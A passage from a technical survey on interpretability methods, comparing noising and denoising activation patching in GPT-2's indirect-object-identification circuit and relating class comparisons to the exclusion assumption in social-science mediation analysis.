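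Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction in six IOI heads by moving each patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This helps explain why *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* found nearly equal noising and denoising effects for attention heads on one dataset. The prompts in that dataset differed only in a pronoun, so both δ_M and δ_B were small.

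Interaction is rare in many of the models that researchers use to test circuit discovery methods. Tracr compiles a written program into transformer weights, so researchers already know the network's circuit. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in the benchmark InterpBench, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, it was zero for nearly half of the cases in which patching changed the output. A good score on such models therefore doesn't show that a method can handle interaction.

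### The same component in two input classes

Take a toy model with one component m and a bypass b, whose output is

Y = m + b + 0.5·m·b.

Both m and b are 0 on corrupted inputs. On clean inputs of class 1, both are 1. On clean inputs of class 2, m is 1 and b is 3.

Denoising m gives an output of 1 in both classes, so its PIE is 1 in both. Noising m lowers the output from 2.5 to 1 in class 1 and from 5.5 to 3 in class 2, so its NIE is 1.5 in class 1 and 2.5 in class 2. Since m has the same values in both classes, the whole difference in NIE comes from the product term, whose curvature of 0.5 multiplies a bypass change of 1 in class 1 and 3 in class 2. A researcher who only used noising might wrongly conclude that m has a special role in class 2.

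Heimersheim and Nanda compared noising and denoising using OR and AND gates, which fit the same scheme. For values of 0 and 1, an OR gate computes m + b − m·b, which has negative curvature, and an AND gate computes m·b, which has positive curvature. In every row of the table, m is 0 on corrupted inputs and 1 on clean inputs, and b starts at 0.

| Output | Class | Clean value of b | Total effect | PIE of m | NIE of m | INT |
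|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m + b + 0.5·m·b | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| m + b + 0.5·m·b | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| m OR b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| m OR b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| m AND b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m AND b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR gate, b is a backup available only in class 2. The model produces the same output and m works normally in both classes, but noising m has an effect only in class 1. The researcher would wrongly conclude that m is idle in class 2.

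*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes how the effect of removing a neuron from a language model could depend on the prompt. One neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either can activate a third component that predicts country names. On prompts with both kinds of term, removing one neuron would make little difference because the other would still activate the third component. On prompts with only geographical terms, removing the geography neuron would break the prediction.

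Denoising gives the right result for the toy model only because the corrupted bypass is the same in both classes. If b had a corrupted value b', the PIE of m would be 1 + 0.5·b', so a corrupted value of 2 in class 2 would raise the PIE in that class to 2. Denoising can also miss a necessary component, as it does with the AND gate.

### How often the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised and denoised every attention head on five tasks, ranked the heads by each average effect, and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For GPT-2 small the results were:

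| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The gender cue changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer a later year. The researchers also tested larger GPT-2 models and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The correlation fell to 0.15 for IOI with three new names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

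The two IOI rows come from the same model and task, so the choice of corrupted prompt alone can determine whether noising and denoising agree. The low values may overstate the practical disagreement, though, because a rank correlation weights every head equally, and tiny differences in effect can move heads with near-zero effects by many ranks.

### Which heads each method ranks too low

The results for individual IOI heads show that the disagreement also affects the most important ones. These averages come from 1,000 prompt pairs with three new names, and the ranks run from 1 to 144:

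| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
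| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of any head when the rest of the model is corrupted, but noising it in a clean run lowers the metric by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels almost 90% of the PIE. Noising head 9.6, another name mover, even improves the answer on average. Ranking heads by noising alone would place head 9.6 among the three most harmful in the model.

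The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also rank low under noising. They rank between 4 and 12 by PIE and between 15 and 128 by NIE.

Denoising misses the earlier part of the circuit instead. Nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, does by PIE. These heads signal that a name is repeated, but the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the signal to act on. The prompt doesn't contain Mary or John either, so restoring a signal about which name to avoid can do little to raise Mary's logit relative to John's.

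Swapping the two names in the corrupted prompt makes noising and denoising agree, but it does not recover the four induction heads. Noising then ranks all four outside the top 26, including 5.5, which it ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses three new names. Making the interaction small can therefore also remove the contrast needed to detect a component.

### Self-repair

Much of the negative interaction around the name movers comes from self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a removed component. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports this effect in the IOI circuit, where knocking out the name movers barely reduced the logit difference.

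Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. Using a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, they replaced each attention head's output in turn with its output on unrelated text, and they repeated the measurement in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average.

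The repair also varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was much smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it was larger, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, Rushing and Nanda found no clear correlation between the direct effect on a token and the loss from replacing the head. Such uneven repair could make a head's noising effect differ between input classes even when its direct effect is the same.

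Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. If a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, removing the head shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step may account for 30% of the repair of direct effects.

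In the IOI task, negative name movers also contribute to self-repair. They suppress names that the model is already about to predict, so they subtract less once a name mover is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10, and finds that the backup heads work by a qualitatively different mechanism. A negative interaction can therefore come from a backup head that copies the same name, a negative name mover that suppresses it less, or a change in scale.

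### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed effects with more than one sufficient cause. In an example of overdetermination that Mueller takes from this literature, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had not. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that a but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without a particular cause, fails in both cases. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about interventions on networks.

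Overdetermination and preemption can produce identical patching results. Suppose that m and b can each produce an output of 1 alone. Under overdetermination, both are active in the clean run. Under preemption, m suppresses b, so b becomes active only when m is missing. In both cases, the clean, noised and denoised runs all give 1 and the corrupted run gives 0. The PIE of m is 1, its NIE is 0 and the interaction is −1. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to check whether b is active in the clean run.

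Mueller treats backup heads as an example of preemption and writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component but not its backup. This can be true only if the backup is incomplete, because a complete backup would leave the output unchanged after the main component was ablated. Backups are often incomplete in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier result in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, and argue that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to detect.

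One remedy for preemption, from Joseph Halpern's work on causation, is to hold some variables fixed during the test. He calls these variables witnesses, which are different from the recanting witness in mediation analysis. In the toy example, noising m while holding b at its clean value, where b is inactive, lowers the output to 0 and reveals m's effect. Path patching similarly keeps the other heads at their original values. This remedy fails under overdetermination because b is already active, so the researcher has to patch m and b together.

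It is less clear how often true overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, and that causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But Mueller argues against treating a few missed components as harmless, because models may encode some phenomena more redundantly than others. Noising would then make the components behind the more redundantly encoded phenomena look weaker.

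### Interactions within a group of components

Researchers often rank components one at a time and then remove them as a group, for instance to measure a circuit's faithfulness. Let Y(∅) be the clean output and Y(A, B) the output after noising components A and B together. The joint effect is

Y(∅) − Y(A, B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅) is the cross-component interaction. It equals the change in A's noising effect once B is already corrupted, and vice versa.

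Every subset of at least two components adds an interaction term. Three components therefore have three pairwise terms and one three-way term, while the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 325 pairwise terms and more than 67 million interaction terms in total. Measuring PIE, NIE and INT for each head does not determine any of these terms.

In an AND gate, each component matters less once the other is gone, so xINT is negative, even though the INT between m and its bypass is positive. In an OR gate, each component matters more once the other is gone, so xINT is positive, while the INT is negative.

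Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large cross-component interaction by comparing three knockouts of GPT-2 small on the same 1,000 IOI pairs, using activations from the corrupted prompts:

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from noising the circuit alone. This held on average and in 860 individual pairs. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. When the circuit is intact, the other heads favour the correct name, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is noised, they favour the wrong name, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1. A faithfulness test measures the effect of the other heads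 only when the circuit is intact.

Pairwise tests show more clearly which heads interact. All 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative xINT, which fits an AND structure in which the S-inhibition heads depend on the signal from the earlier heads. A positive xINT is harder to interpret. Backup head 10.2 has a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers are corrupted, as expected from an OR structure. But S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative name mover 10.7 also have a positive xINT, of 0.63, although neither replaces the other. Corrupting head 8.6 halves the harm that 10.7 does, so the noising effect of 10.7 rises from −1.25 to −0.62.

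A single head's INT also doesn't reliably show which heads it interacts with. Corrupting the name movers hardly changes the noising effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, with a cross-component interaction of at most 0.02 in size, even though all three heads have a negative INT, which could suggest that they back up the name movers.

The same analysis found unsuspected compensation between two MLPs in the Greater-Than circuit. Removing only MLP 1 lowered the model's score by 0.374, and removing only MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so each MLP matters more when the other is missing. An earlier account had described the early MLPs mainly as a chain.

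### Sorting connections into gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the difference between noising and denoising to classify connections. They define three types of gate at a receiving component: AND, OR and ADDER, which sums its inputs. Noising can recover complete AND and ADDER gates, and denoising can recover complete OR and ADDER gates. They therefore search for a circuit with each method and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

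A step-by-step noising search can find part of an OR gate, but which part it finds depends on the order in which it tests the components. If it tests A first, corrupting A has no effect because B is still clean, so the search discards A. With A still corrupted, corrupting B breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares this ambiguity to overdetermination.

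Chen and colleagues checked the labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. When they matched the connections to the roles in the 2022 circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

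This supports using the gates to summarize many connections, but the labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, the method can mislabel ADDER connections as AND connections, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about equal in size. Their combined circuits were not noticeably more faithful than circuits found by noising alone, but removing them damaged the model more, which suggests that they are more complete. The positive interaction between heads 8.6 and 10.7 shows that a connection can have the sign of an OR gate without being a backup.

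A joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects is just as easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that in Geneformer, a model of single-cell biology, joint ablation effects were only 0.74 times the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 times for triples. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but ablating two parts that can replace each other, as in an OR gate, does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A shortfall is also expected when the parts lie on the same path or when the effect cannot grow much further.

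A single signed score for each pair of components can also miss interactions among three or more. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that returns 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing any two of them doesn't help predict the output. Some standard pair scores are therefore zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving them scores of 1/4 or −1/4.

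Aghilar and colleagues instead measure how much a component improves the prediction in every combination of the other components. They report its smallest gain, its redundancy (its gain when acting alone minus its smallest gain), and its synergy (its largest gain minus its gain when acting alone). They tested all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads, which gives 512 contexts for each head. Noising a head resembles measuring its gain with the other nine intact, and denoising it resembles measuring its gain with the other nine masked. Name mover 9.6 has a negative smallest gain, so it makes the prediction worse in at least one context, which is consistent with its negative noising effect.

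### Evidence that neuron effects mostly add

Components may usually interact less strongly than the IOI heads do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined groups of 12 MLP neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions required two steps, such as identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* and then naming Scar as the answer. Yavuz patched in activations from the first step's question and measured how far the model's preference moved from Scar towards Simba.

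The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the subset effects well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.84 and 0.90. The joint effects averaged about 80% of the sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects by more than the threshold, which was at least 5% of the full group's effect.

Even so, in 17 of the 28 cases in which the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This can happen without any interaction. If Scar leads the other answer by 2 logits and each subset reduces that lead by 2.5, either subset is enough to change the answer, even if their effects on the logits add. An OR structure in the model's answers can therefore come from the threshold between two answers instead of from backup components.

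The study is still weak evidence that interactions are small in general. Yavuz chose the neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, which tends to leave out neurons that matter only in combination. The subsets also show only interactions within the group of 12, whereas INT measures the interaction between a neuron and its whole bypass. Numerical noise could also hide smaller interactions.

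### Whether to remove the interaction

A researcher who wants to describe a network as modular, with each component making a fixed contribution, has a reason to remove the interaction. Denoising removes it for one component at a time. But ranking components by PIE misses most of the early IOI circuit, and choosing a closer corrupted prompt can hide the same heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a truly modular description would have to explain and control for interactions, and that only a full combinatorial or recursive search could guarantee this. Such a search is not feasible in large models.

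They propose using INT as a diagnostic instead. It takes little extra compute, because a researcher who has already noised every component needs to add only one denoising run per component, or 144 per prompt pair for the heads of GPT-2 small. If INT is large, the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, and a ranking based on noising alone may be misleading.

The evidence is stronger for this use than for inferring a head's role from the sign of its INT. In the IOI circuit, the signs largely match the known groups, but Wang and colleagues had already identified those groups, partly by knocking out several heads at once. Early heads and negative name movers also both have a positive INT, even though early heads help the model and negative name movers harm it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that the interactions would be hard to interpret in a model whose functions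 are more spread out.

For two input classes, the decomposition gives a direct check:

difference in NIE = difference in PIE + difference in INT.

In the first toy model, this is 1.0 = 0 + 1.0, so the difference in noising effects is not evidence that m works differently in class 2. A difference in the PIE doesn't prove a different role either, because the PIE depends on the corrupted state of the bypass and on how later layers respond. According to the curvature formula, a larger INT in one class can come from a larger change in the component, a larger change in the bypass, or a different response in the later layers. A researcher can measure the first two by comparing activations in the clean and corrupted runs.

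## The exclusion assumption behind comparisons of input classes

Patching measures a component's effect in each input class, even if interaction makes that effect hard to interpret. Another inference takes less work because it needs no patching. If the total effect is larger in one class, the researcher attributes the difference to a component that the class should affect. The conditions for this inference come from social science.

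### How social scientists use group differences

In one of two typical cases that Fu and Slough describe, a field experiment in the Philippines gave randomly chosen villages a programme that connected them to state services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the programme made village leaders about 10 percentage points more likely to report risk information to a government task force. The effect was larger where leaders had initially doubted the government's capacity to meet needs. The researchers took this difference as evidence that the programme worked by raising leaders' opinion of the government's competence.

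In the other case, researchers rejected a mechanism because they found no difference in the effect. Their study of American local media found that voters know more about politics when more of the people in their media market live in their own state. News coverage or campaign advertising could explain this. Campaigns advertise in election season, so the researchers checked whether the effect was larger then. It was not, so they rejected the advertising explanation.

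In the version of their paper published in 2026, Fu and Slough estimate that 95% of the political science articles that report heterogeneous effects use them to learn about mechanisms. Their earlier estimate was 82%. They accept the Philippine inference only under an added assumption and reject the inference about advertising.

### The assumption, step by step

The argument starts from the average total effect within a group. If X is a moderator and x is one of its values, the conditional average treatment effect is

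CATE(x) = the average of Y(a) − Y(a') over all cases with X = x.

The total effect in each case is the sum of an indirect effect (IE) and a direct effect (DE):

IE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), and DE = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)).

The indirect effect is the effect of changing only the mediator, which is what denoising measures. The direct effect is the effect of changing everything else while holding the mediator at its treated value. Fu and Slough prefer to interpret the direct effect as the combined effect of all other mechanisms. AIE(x) and ADE(x) are the average indirect and direct effects among cases with X = x.

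A mechanism is active if its indirect effect is not zero in at least one case. A mechanism detector variable is a moderator for which the average indirect effect (AIE) differs between some pair of values, so that AIE(x) ≠ AIE(x'). Such a variable may change how much the treatment affects the mediator, or how much the mediator affects the outcome. Fu and Slough note that applied researchers generally ignore the second possibility and so overlook some candidates.

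Researchers don't know in advance whether their moderator is a detector. They observe only a difference between CATEs, which has two parts:

CATE(x) − CATE(x') = [AIE(x) − AIE(x')] + [ADE(x) − ADE(x')].

The exclusion assumption is that ADE(x) = ADE(x'), which makes the second bracket zero. The difference in total effects then equals the difference in indirect effects. If exclusion fails, some or all of the observed difference comes from other mechanisms.

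The 2026 version illustrates this with an experiment that tells some voters that an incumbent is corrupt. A voter's liking for the incumbent is

u = −λc + p + e,

where c is 1 for voters who receive the information and 0 for the others, λ is the voter's aversion to corruption, p is partisan alignment with the incumbent, and e covers everything else. The information lowers u by λ, which might be 0.2 for a tolerant voter and 0.8 for a strict one. This difference correctly reveals that the information works through distaste for corruption. Supporters and opponents of the incumbent don't differ in the effect, because p is the same with and without the information and cancels out.

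Exclusion holds in this model because the information can affect the voter's opinion in no other way. It could easily fail in the example of voters after a natural disaster, because their prior beliefs may affect motivated reasoning, such as how readily they excuse a politician they favour, as well as how much they learn. A difference between groups could then come from motivated reasoning rather than learning.

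Groups may still differ in other respects. A moderator can change the level of another mediator, provided it does not change how much that mediator contributes to the treatment effect. Because the assumption concerns an average, a larger effect along one of the other routes can also offset a smaller effect along another.

### What a difference shows, and what its absence leaves open

Proposition 1 in Fu and Slough's 2025 version states that if exclusion holds, the mechanism M directly affects the outcome, and the CATE differs between values of X, then X is a mechanism detector variable for M. Two different averages cannot both be zero, so M is active in at least one case. The condition on the outcome rules out outcomes that are non-linear functions of what the mechanism affects. In the corruption example, liking for a candidate satisfies this condition, but vote choice does not.

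Proposition 2 covers the absence of a difference under the same conditions. Either X is not a detector for M, or M has no detector at all. A corollary adds that M can lack a detector even if it is active. A researcher who finds no difference is therefore left with three possible explanations:

- The mechanism is inactive.
- The mechanism is active and its effect varies, but not with this moderator.
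- The mechanism is active and has the same average effect in every group, whichever moderator defines the groups.

The study of local media could not distinguish these. For example, voters might remember what they learned from advertisements long after an election, in which case the effect of advertising would be similar all year.

Small samples make the problem worse because a study can easily miss a real difference. Fu and Slough recommend measuring several candidate detectors for each mechanism. Suppose effects differ by age but not by income. If exclusion holds for both, the mechanism is active, and the researcher was wrong to expect income to moderate it. However, each added candidate detector needs its own defence of exclusion.

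Fu and Slough also suggest a way to use the size of a difference when exclusion is doubtful. The researcher specifies in advance how large a difference to expect through the mechanism of interest and how large a difference other routes could produce. A Bayesian calculation then gives the probability that the mechanism is active, and can also show how strong the other routes would have to be to bring that probability below 50%. These inputs are hard to choose because, as Fu and Slough acknowledge, most theories in social science predict the direction of a difference but not its size.

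### Exclusion and sequential ignorability

Comparing groups does not require sequential ignorability, the assumption in mediation analysis about why people who receive the same treatment have different values of the mediator. It instead requires exclusion, the assumption that the average direct effect is the same in each group. Neither assumption implies the other, so comparing groups is not necessarily more cautious than mediation analysis.

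Suppose a trial assigns a drug at random and then decides by lottery who takes aspirin, with better odds for patients on the drug. Sequential ignorability holds because nothing about the patients determines who takes aspirin. Exclusion still fails for age if the drug's direct effect is larger in older patients.

Now suppose that patients choose how much aspirin to take, and sicker patients take more. Illness then confounds the effect of aspirin on the outcome, so sequential ignorability fails. But exclusion holds for age if the drug's direct effect has the same average in young and old patients.

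Fu and Slough conclude that comparing groups is neither more nor less agnostic than mediation analysis. Comparing groups has the practical advantage of not requiring researchers to measure the mediator, but this matters little in a network.

### Group differences as a substitute for randomising the mediator

Statisticians had already used group differences to estimate a mediator's effect. Ten Have and colleagues and Dunn and Bentall published versions of the method in 2007, as did Albert in 2008. The method relies on an instrumental variable, which changes the mediator, is unrelated to unmeasured confounders, and affects the outcome only through the mediator. The instrument is the interaction between group and treatment, which is the extra shift in the mediator that the treatment causes in one group compared with another. The treatment can't be the instrument because it may also affect the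 outcome directly.

Suppose that a treatment raises the outcome by 3 in group 1 and by 5 in group 2, and that it raises the mediator by 1 in group 1 and by 2 in group 2. If the mediator's effect is linear, then in each group

total effect = direct effect + (effect per unit of the mediator) × (shift in the mediator).

Group 2 has one more unit of mediator shift and two more units of outcome. If the groups differ in no other way, each unit of the mediator adds 2 to the outcome. But the data also fit other explanations:

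| Effect per unit of the mediator | Direct effect, group 1 | Direct effect, group 2 | Total effect, group 1 | Total effect, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2·1 = 3 | 1 + 2·2 = 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 1·1 = 3 | 3 + 1·2 = 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 + 0·1 = 3 | 5 + 0·2 = 5 |

Exclusion holds only in the top row. In the middle row the mechanism has half the estimated effect, and in the bottom row it has none. A larger sample would make the numbers 3, 5, 1 and 2 more precise but would not show which row is correct. The mediator's effect is therefore not identified without exclusion.

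In general, the estimate equals

true effect per unit + (difference in direct effects) ÷ (difference in mediator shifts).

The error is larger when the mediator shifts differ by less. If they differed by 0.1 instead of 1, a difference of 0.2 between the direct effects would change the estimate by 2.

Equal direct effects are enough for Proposition 1 but not for this estimate. Suppose both direct effects are zero and a unit of the mediator adds 3 in group 1 and 2.5 in group 2. The total effects are again 3 and 5. The conclusion that the mechanism is active is correct, but the estimate of 2 is wrong for both groups.

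### The assumptions of the instrumental-variable method

The earlier versions of the method assumed that each effect is the same for everyone. Small (2018), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, lets the effects vary between people. The model for person i, with treatment r (0 or 1) and mediator value m, is

Y_i(r, m) = Y_i(0, 0) + θ_Mi·m + θ_Ri·r,

where θ_Mi is the effect of one unit of the mediator on that person and θ_Ri is the direct effect of the treatment. The formula has no product of r and m, so INT is zero by assumption. Besides a randomised treatment and a linear relation between the baseline variables and the untreated outcome, the method requires three conditions:

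1. The treatment shifts the mediator by different amounts in different groups.
2. The average direct effect is the same in every group, and so is the average effect of the mediator.
3. Among people with the same treatment and baseline variables, the level of the mediator is independent of the size of its effect.

Condition 2 includes the exclusion assumption. Condition 3 is weaker than sequential ignorability because it allows the mediator to be related to the outcomes people would have had without the treatment.

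The first regression predicts the mediator from the treatment, the baseline variables and the product of the treatment with each baseline variable. The second predicts the outcome from the treatment, the baseline variables and the predicted mediator. In the second regression, the coefficient on the treatment estimates the direct effect, and the coefficient on the predicted mediator estimates the mediator's effect.

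Small applied the method to PROSPECT, a trial of care for older patients with depression, to estimate how much of the intervention's benefit came from antidepressants. In the intervention group, a depression specialist worked with the patient and the patient's doctor. The data cover 297 patients, and the outcome is a depression score after four months. The intervention multiplied the odds of antidepressant use by 6.7. Other illnesses could confound the estimate, since they discourage patients from taking another medicine and also make depression more likely. The baseline variables were whether patients had ever used antidepressants and how much they used them at the start, on a scale from 0 to 4.

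An ordinary regression, which requires sequential ignorability, estimated that antidepressants lowered the score by 1.02 points and that the intervention lowered it directly by another 1.67. The instrumental-variable estimates were 2.87 and 0.94. All four confidence intervals included zero.

### How far the estimates depend on exclusion

Small's sensitivity analysis replaces condition 2 with specific assumed violations of it. The parameter τ_R is how much the direct effect changes per unit of a baseline variable, and τ_M is the same quantity for the mediator's effect. For each pair of values, the researcher subtracts the assumed differences from the outcome and estimates the effects again. In the example with total effects of 3 and 5, the researcher might assume that the direct effect is 1 larger in group 2. That group's total effect then falls to 4, and the estimate becomes (4 − 3) ÷ (2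 − 1) = 1, as in the middle row of the table.

In PROSPECT, Small tried 16 combinations in which the effects changed by zero or one point per unit. Letting only the direct effect rise by one point per step on the scale of antidepressant use changed the estimated effect of the drugs from −2.87, a benefit, to 1.73, a harm. Over all 16 combinations, the estimates ranged from −2.87 to 5.33, and every confidence interval included zero. The data alone therefore provide little evidence about whether the drugs helped, and the sign of the estimate depends on an assumption that cannot be tested in the trial.

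Guo, Small and colleagues (2016), in *Mediation Analysis for Count and Zero-Inflated Count Data Without Sequential Ignorability*, write that exclusion "cannot be formally tested". They propose testing it partially by checking whether the interaction between group and treatment also affects other known intermediate variables. They used this test in a trial with 790 Detroit families, in which interviewers encouraged caregivers to look after their children's teeth. The mediator was whether caregivers made sure the child brushed at bedtime, so they checked whether the interactions they used as instruments were also associated with other habits, such as giving the child snacks without sugar. The test covers only the routes that researchers have thought of and measured, so Guo and colleagues too add a sensitivity analysis.

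### Exclusion in a network

All of these papers are about people, so applying exclusion to a network is an inference from their definitions. In the network, the cases are prompt pairs, the treatment is the switch from corrupted to clean, the moderator is the input class, and the mediator is a component's activation. For head 9.9 in the IOI task, exclusion means that switching everything except that head from corrupted to clean changes the logit difference by the same average amount in both classes.

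The exclusion assumption can fail if the interaction between a component and its bypass differs between input classes, even when the pure direct effect (PDE) is the same in both. This is because Fu and Slough's direct effect holds the component at its clean value, so in patching terms it equals the PDE plus the interaction (INT).

The earlier AND gate, whose bypass b switches on only in class 2, shows how this happens. Restoring m alone never changes the output, so all of the total effect (0 in class 1 and 1 in class 2) counts as direct. The exclusion assumption fails, and m counts as inactive even though the output in class 2 depends on it.

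Fu and Slough state that their results also hold for other ways of dividing the total effect. Adding INT to the indirect effect instead of to the direct effect gives the NIE, which noising measures, and leaves the PDE as the direct effect. For the AND gate, the NIE is 0 in class 1 and 1 in class 2, while the PDE is 0 in both, so exclusion holds and the class difference correctly shows that m is active. Anyone who claims that exclusion holds therefore has to specify which direct effect they mean.

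Finding no difference between classes is just as ambiguous. In the earlier OR gate, with a backup only in class 2, the total effect is 1 in both classes. Under denoising, m is active and has the same effect in both, which is one of the possibilities in Fu and Slough's corollary. Under noising, the effect of m falls from 1 in class 1 to 0 in class 2 while the direct effect rises from 0 to 1, so the total effect stays the same.

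Neither division helps if the bypass has a larger effect in one class. In the earlier toy model with the output m + b + 0.5·m·b, m does the same thing in both classes, but the total effects are 2.5 and 5.5. A researcher who assumed exclusion would attribute the whole difference of 3 to m, whereas noising attributes 1 of the 3 to m and denoising attributes none.

Even when exclusion holds, finding that a mechanism is active in at least one case is less informative for a network than for people, because replacing almost any head's output will slightly change the logits on some prompt. The equality behind Proposition 1 is more useful because it measures how much of the model's behaviour varies through the component. If exclusion holds, the difference in total effects equals the difference in the component's average indirect effect.

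### Template, prompt length and number of names

A single head's bypass contains every other head and all the MLPs. A class that changes the contribution of any of these components can violate exclusion for that head. The properties researchers would naturally use to define classes tend to change the contributions of many components at once.

Sentence templates differ in wording and in the distance between the names. If one template makes the repeated name easier to detect, the S-inhibition heads will send a stronger signal to all three name movers. The total effect may rise partly because head 9.9 copies the right name more reliably, but heads 9.6 and 10.0, which are on paths that bypass 9.9, will do the same. Attributing the whole difference to head 9.9 would wrongly include the contributions of the other two heads.

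Prompt length affects even more of the network. A head's attention weights at each position add up to 1, so extra tokens can take weight away from the names in every head. They also move later words to new positions, which changes the position embeddings that enter the residual stream.

The number of different names can't serve as a moderator under the usual corruption of an IOI prompt, because a moderator has to stay fixed when the treatment changes and this corruption raises the number from two to three. A usable class would have to depend on something both prompts share, such as whether an opening sentence names a bystander. But the bystander would give every name mover another name to copy and the duplicate-token heads another name to compare.

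The original IOI study found this kind of side effect in the S-inhibition heads when it added a sentence with a second "Mary".

Name order is a better choice for defining the classes, because swapping two names leaves the length and the other words unchanged. It still does not guarantee exclusion for a single head. The DAS experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that several heads in layer 8 encode name order together, so a class defined by order could change what each of them contributes.

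Fu and Slough advise treating mechanisms that influence one another as a single mechanism. In the IOI circuit, a researcher might make a claim about the S-inhibition heads and name movers as a group. Grouping them moves some of the differences between classes from the bypass into the mediator, which makes exclusion more plausible, but the claim no longer identifies the responsible head.

At the extreme, the mediator could be the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position. Later layers receive no other input, so the direct effect is zero in every class and exclusion must hold. But this is true for any behaviour, so concluding that the effect passes through the residual stream would not help locate the mechanism.

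### Freezing the component

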